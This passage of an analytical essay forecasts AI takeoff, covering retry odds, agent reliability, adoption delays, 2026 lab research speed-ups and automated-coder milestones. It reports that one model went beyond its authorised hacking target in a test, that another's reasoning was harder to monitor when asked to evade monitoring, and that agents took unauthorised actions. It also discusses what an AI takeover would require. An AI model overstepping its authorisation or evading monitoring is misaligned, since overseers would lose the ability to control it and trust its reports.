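An attacker can often keep trying, while a firm needs a result it can rely on. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20).

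Now suppose a firm wants an agent to process invoices. Each invoice takes ten steps, and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. It would then process only about 60% of invoices correctly (0.95^10). A 40% failure rate is a problem for the firm, although the attacker can make good use of a model that fails even more often. To process 99% of invoices correctly, the agent would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

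The 88% figure assumes that the tries are independent, but real tries often aren't. OpenAI tested how well models work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first try and 68.7% within four tries. If the tries had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. Sol presumably lacked some skill that the remaining tasks required, so trying them again didn't help. Astra solved 88.0% on the first try and 99.2% within four, so a better model can solve tasks that an older one wouldn't solve with more tries.

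Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. If each failure carries a 10% chance that the defenders notice and stop the attacks, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 53%, even with unlimited tries. Firms can retry too, when mistakes are easy to spot. If automatic tests catch every faulty program, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time has about a 94% chance of producing at least one good program in three runs.

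So retrying helps those who can easily recognise success and survive failure. A fraudster who sends out thousands of messages can do both, but a system trying to take over the world couldn't rely on retrying, because its plan would have many steps and a failed attempt could alert every government. It would face the same reliability problem as the firm, with much more at stake.

### Law and habit

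Slow adoption by firms, which is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, needn't slow misuse by the same amount. A bank that wants AI to approve loans has to satisfy regulators, rewrite contracts and retrain staff, while a fraudster can use AI to impersonate the bank without doing any of this.

Misuse has its own obstacles, though. The version of Astra on general sale refuses to create working attacks on software, and OpenAI monitors how people use it. Criminals also risk prison and have to turn stolen access into money. Habit may be more worrying where it slows defence. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker, but users are protected only after someone writes a fix and organisations install it. If installing it takes months, attackers benefit from the same kind of delay that holds back economic growth.

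Of these four reasons, the delay from law and habit has the most evidence, because slow adoption is already visible in the economic data. It is also the most likely to produce a gap of years. But it explains only why economic benefits might come late, and a forecaster still needs a separate reason to think a catastrophe could come early.

### Useful AI that can't cause a catastrophe

Useful AI could also arrive before dangerous AI. AI systems might do any office task lasting up to a day, cheaply and well, but start afresh every morning, have access only to the files they need, and pass their work to a person who checks it. If such systems halved the cost of half of all work over ten years, total costs would fall by a quarter and output would rise by a third. That would add almost 3 percentage points a year to growth, about doubling the world's current rate, even though none of these systems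 could carry out a plan that takes a year.

A long plan is much harder for an AI system than a long list of short tasks. If a plan has 1,000 steps and the system gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it completes the whole plan only about 37% of the time unless it notices and repairs its own mistakes. People opposing the plan would make it harder still by changing the situation while the system worked.

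A system that can think of a dangerous plan also needs resources to carry it out, such as computing power, money, equipment or human helpers, and the people who control them can refuse. Companies could earn a great deal from AI that never has unsupervised access to these resources.

A catastrophe also requires a system, or a person using it, that aims at something harmful or doesn't care about the harm. A more capable system can have safer aims. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would go beyond their authorised target. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while Astra, the more skilled hacker, never did. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one test by the company that sells the model. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's when testers asked it to evade monitoring.

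This safe but useful period may not last, since firms will pay for the missing abilities. An agent that can manage a project for six months is worth more than one that needs new instructions every day, and worth still more if it can spend money and hire people without asking. METR's time horizons suggest that developers are already quickly extending the length of tasks that models can complete, at least in software. Economic success could therefore come first and then lead developers to build much of what a catastrophe would require.

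### What happened by autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, measures of dangerous ability had moved further than economic measures. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous abilities. The rating applies to the model with its safeguards switched off, when it could find previously unknown flaws and use them to break into well-protected browsers. It does not cover what an ordinary customer can do with the version on sale. AI agents also took several unauthorised actions during the year, some of which affected outside organisations.

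The laboratories also reported that AI was speeding up their own research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, six weeks before METR published a detailed study of the company. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). The quotation comes from *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist, which also says OpenAI has rated a newer version of Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. Companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, so an outside estimate is more credible.

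Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). On 5 November, METR reported their conclusion that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this means AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

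That is close to the doubling that Christiano described to Yudkowsky in 2021, although at one company instead of across the whole field. But it doesn't show that the process can sustain itself. In the reactor model, an r of about 0.4 gives a total of 1.7 units for each initial one, so research at Anthropic might settle at 1.7 times its old speed. It might also be passing through 1.7 on its way to something much faster, and one measurement isn't enough to tell which.

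Another reason for doubt is that METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, which have often risen faster than AI's usefulness in real work. Programmers using AI produce far more code but only somewhat more finished software, and AI research may have similar bottlenecks, such as waiting for experiments to run. METR said it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check it. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed evidence could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

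Over the same period, the economy changed only modestly. Just over a fifth of US firms were using AI, unemployment was near 4%, and any effect on national productivity was hard to detect. A comment on *Heretical thoughts on AI* had suggested that people who believe in a gradual takeoff should expect it to happen "without economic consequences", which fits the year fairly well.

Kokotajlo proposed judging a takeoff by signs other than growth, namely whether small failures warn of large ones, whether many people are worried, whether several projects are competitive, whether their systems differ from one another, and whether the world is changing in strange ways. Several of these signs are clearly present in 2026, though growth is still ordinary. So far, he has been right that output is a poor gauge, and Yudkowsky was right that output could stay flat while AI advanced. Christiano was right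 that useful and profitable systems would arrive well before any catastrophe, and that people would see these systems coming.

Christiano now fears there will be much less warning. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano gave talks and an interview in November 2026 in which he predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. If a takeover happened by the end of 2027, his 2018 forecast would almost certainly fail, because after three years of 3% growth, world output would have to grow by about 83% in the fourth year to complete a doubling. Mother Jones notes that such early dates are unusual even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

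None of the developments of 2026 is an existential threat in itself. Being able to break into a computer doesn't enable a model to kill everyone or hold power permanently, because people can disconnect machines, repair the flaws and restore their data. People could still respond to the unauthorised agents, and their developers could still change or stop them. Faster research is dangerous indirectly, because it leaves less time to make the next systems safe. How dangerous that is depends on what those systems can do, what goals they pursue and how people respond.

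### The automated coder

If growth gives poor warning, forecasters need another milestone. The AI Futures Project uses the "automated coder", a milestone inside AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point when the leading AI company would rather give up its human programmers than its coding AI.

Engineers can still be useful to a company that has an automated coder. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software a month with people and AI together, 60 with AI alone and 50 with people alone. If it had to give up either the people or the AI, it would give up the people, so it has an automated coder. But firing them would cut its output by 40 units a month, so it might never do so.

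The automated coder milestone could arrive with no visible effect on the economy, because it concerns a few thousand engineers at one company. It matters because coding is a large part of AI research, so an automated coder could bring forward whatever comes next, useful or dangerous. Outsiders can't observe what a company would do if forced to choose, so a forecast about the milestone may come true without anyone being able to prove it.

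The group first used METR's time horizons to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. It came to see big problems with this method, since nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend will bend upwards, which can change the forecast date a great deal. By August, Lifland and colleagues had added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", or how many times faster AI makes the companies' engineers. They prefer the uplift method.

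That method tracks uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI doesn't help. Suppose AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months. It reaches 1 after six months, 2 after a year and 4 after eighteen months, when engineers work five times as fast. The forecaster extends this trend until it reaches the uplift expected from an automated coder. The forecaster must still guess what that uplift is, and developers have previously misjudged how much AI speeds them up.

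In November, the group's main forecast was for a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 (median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 (median) |
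| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the update's authors | Probably 2027 |

The first two dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's August update moved its dates only slightly earlier. The large change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues say the speed-up METR estimated is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very fast progress. Coding is part of research, so their new forecast implies an automated coder will probably also arrive by the end of 2027.

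They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they doubted that any would change the main conclusion. Their date assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Mowshowitz thinks the date is somewhat too early. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.
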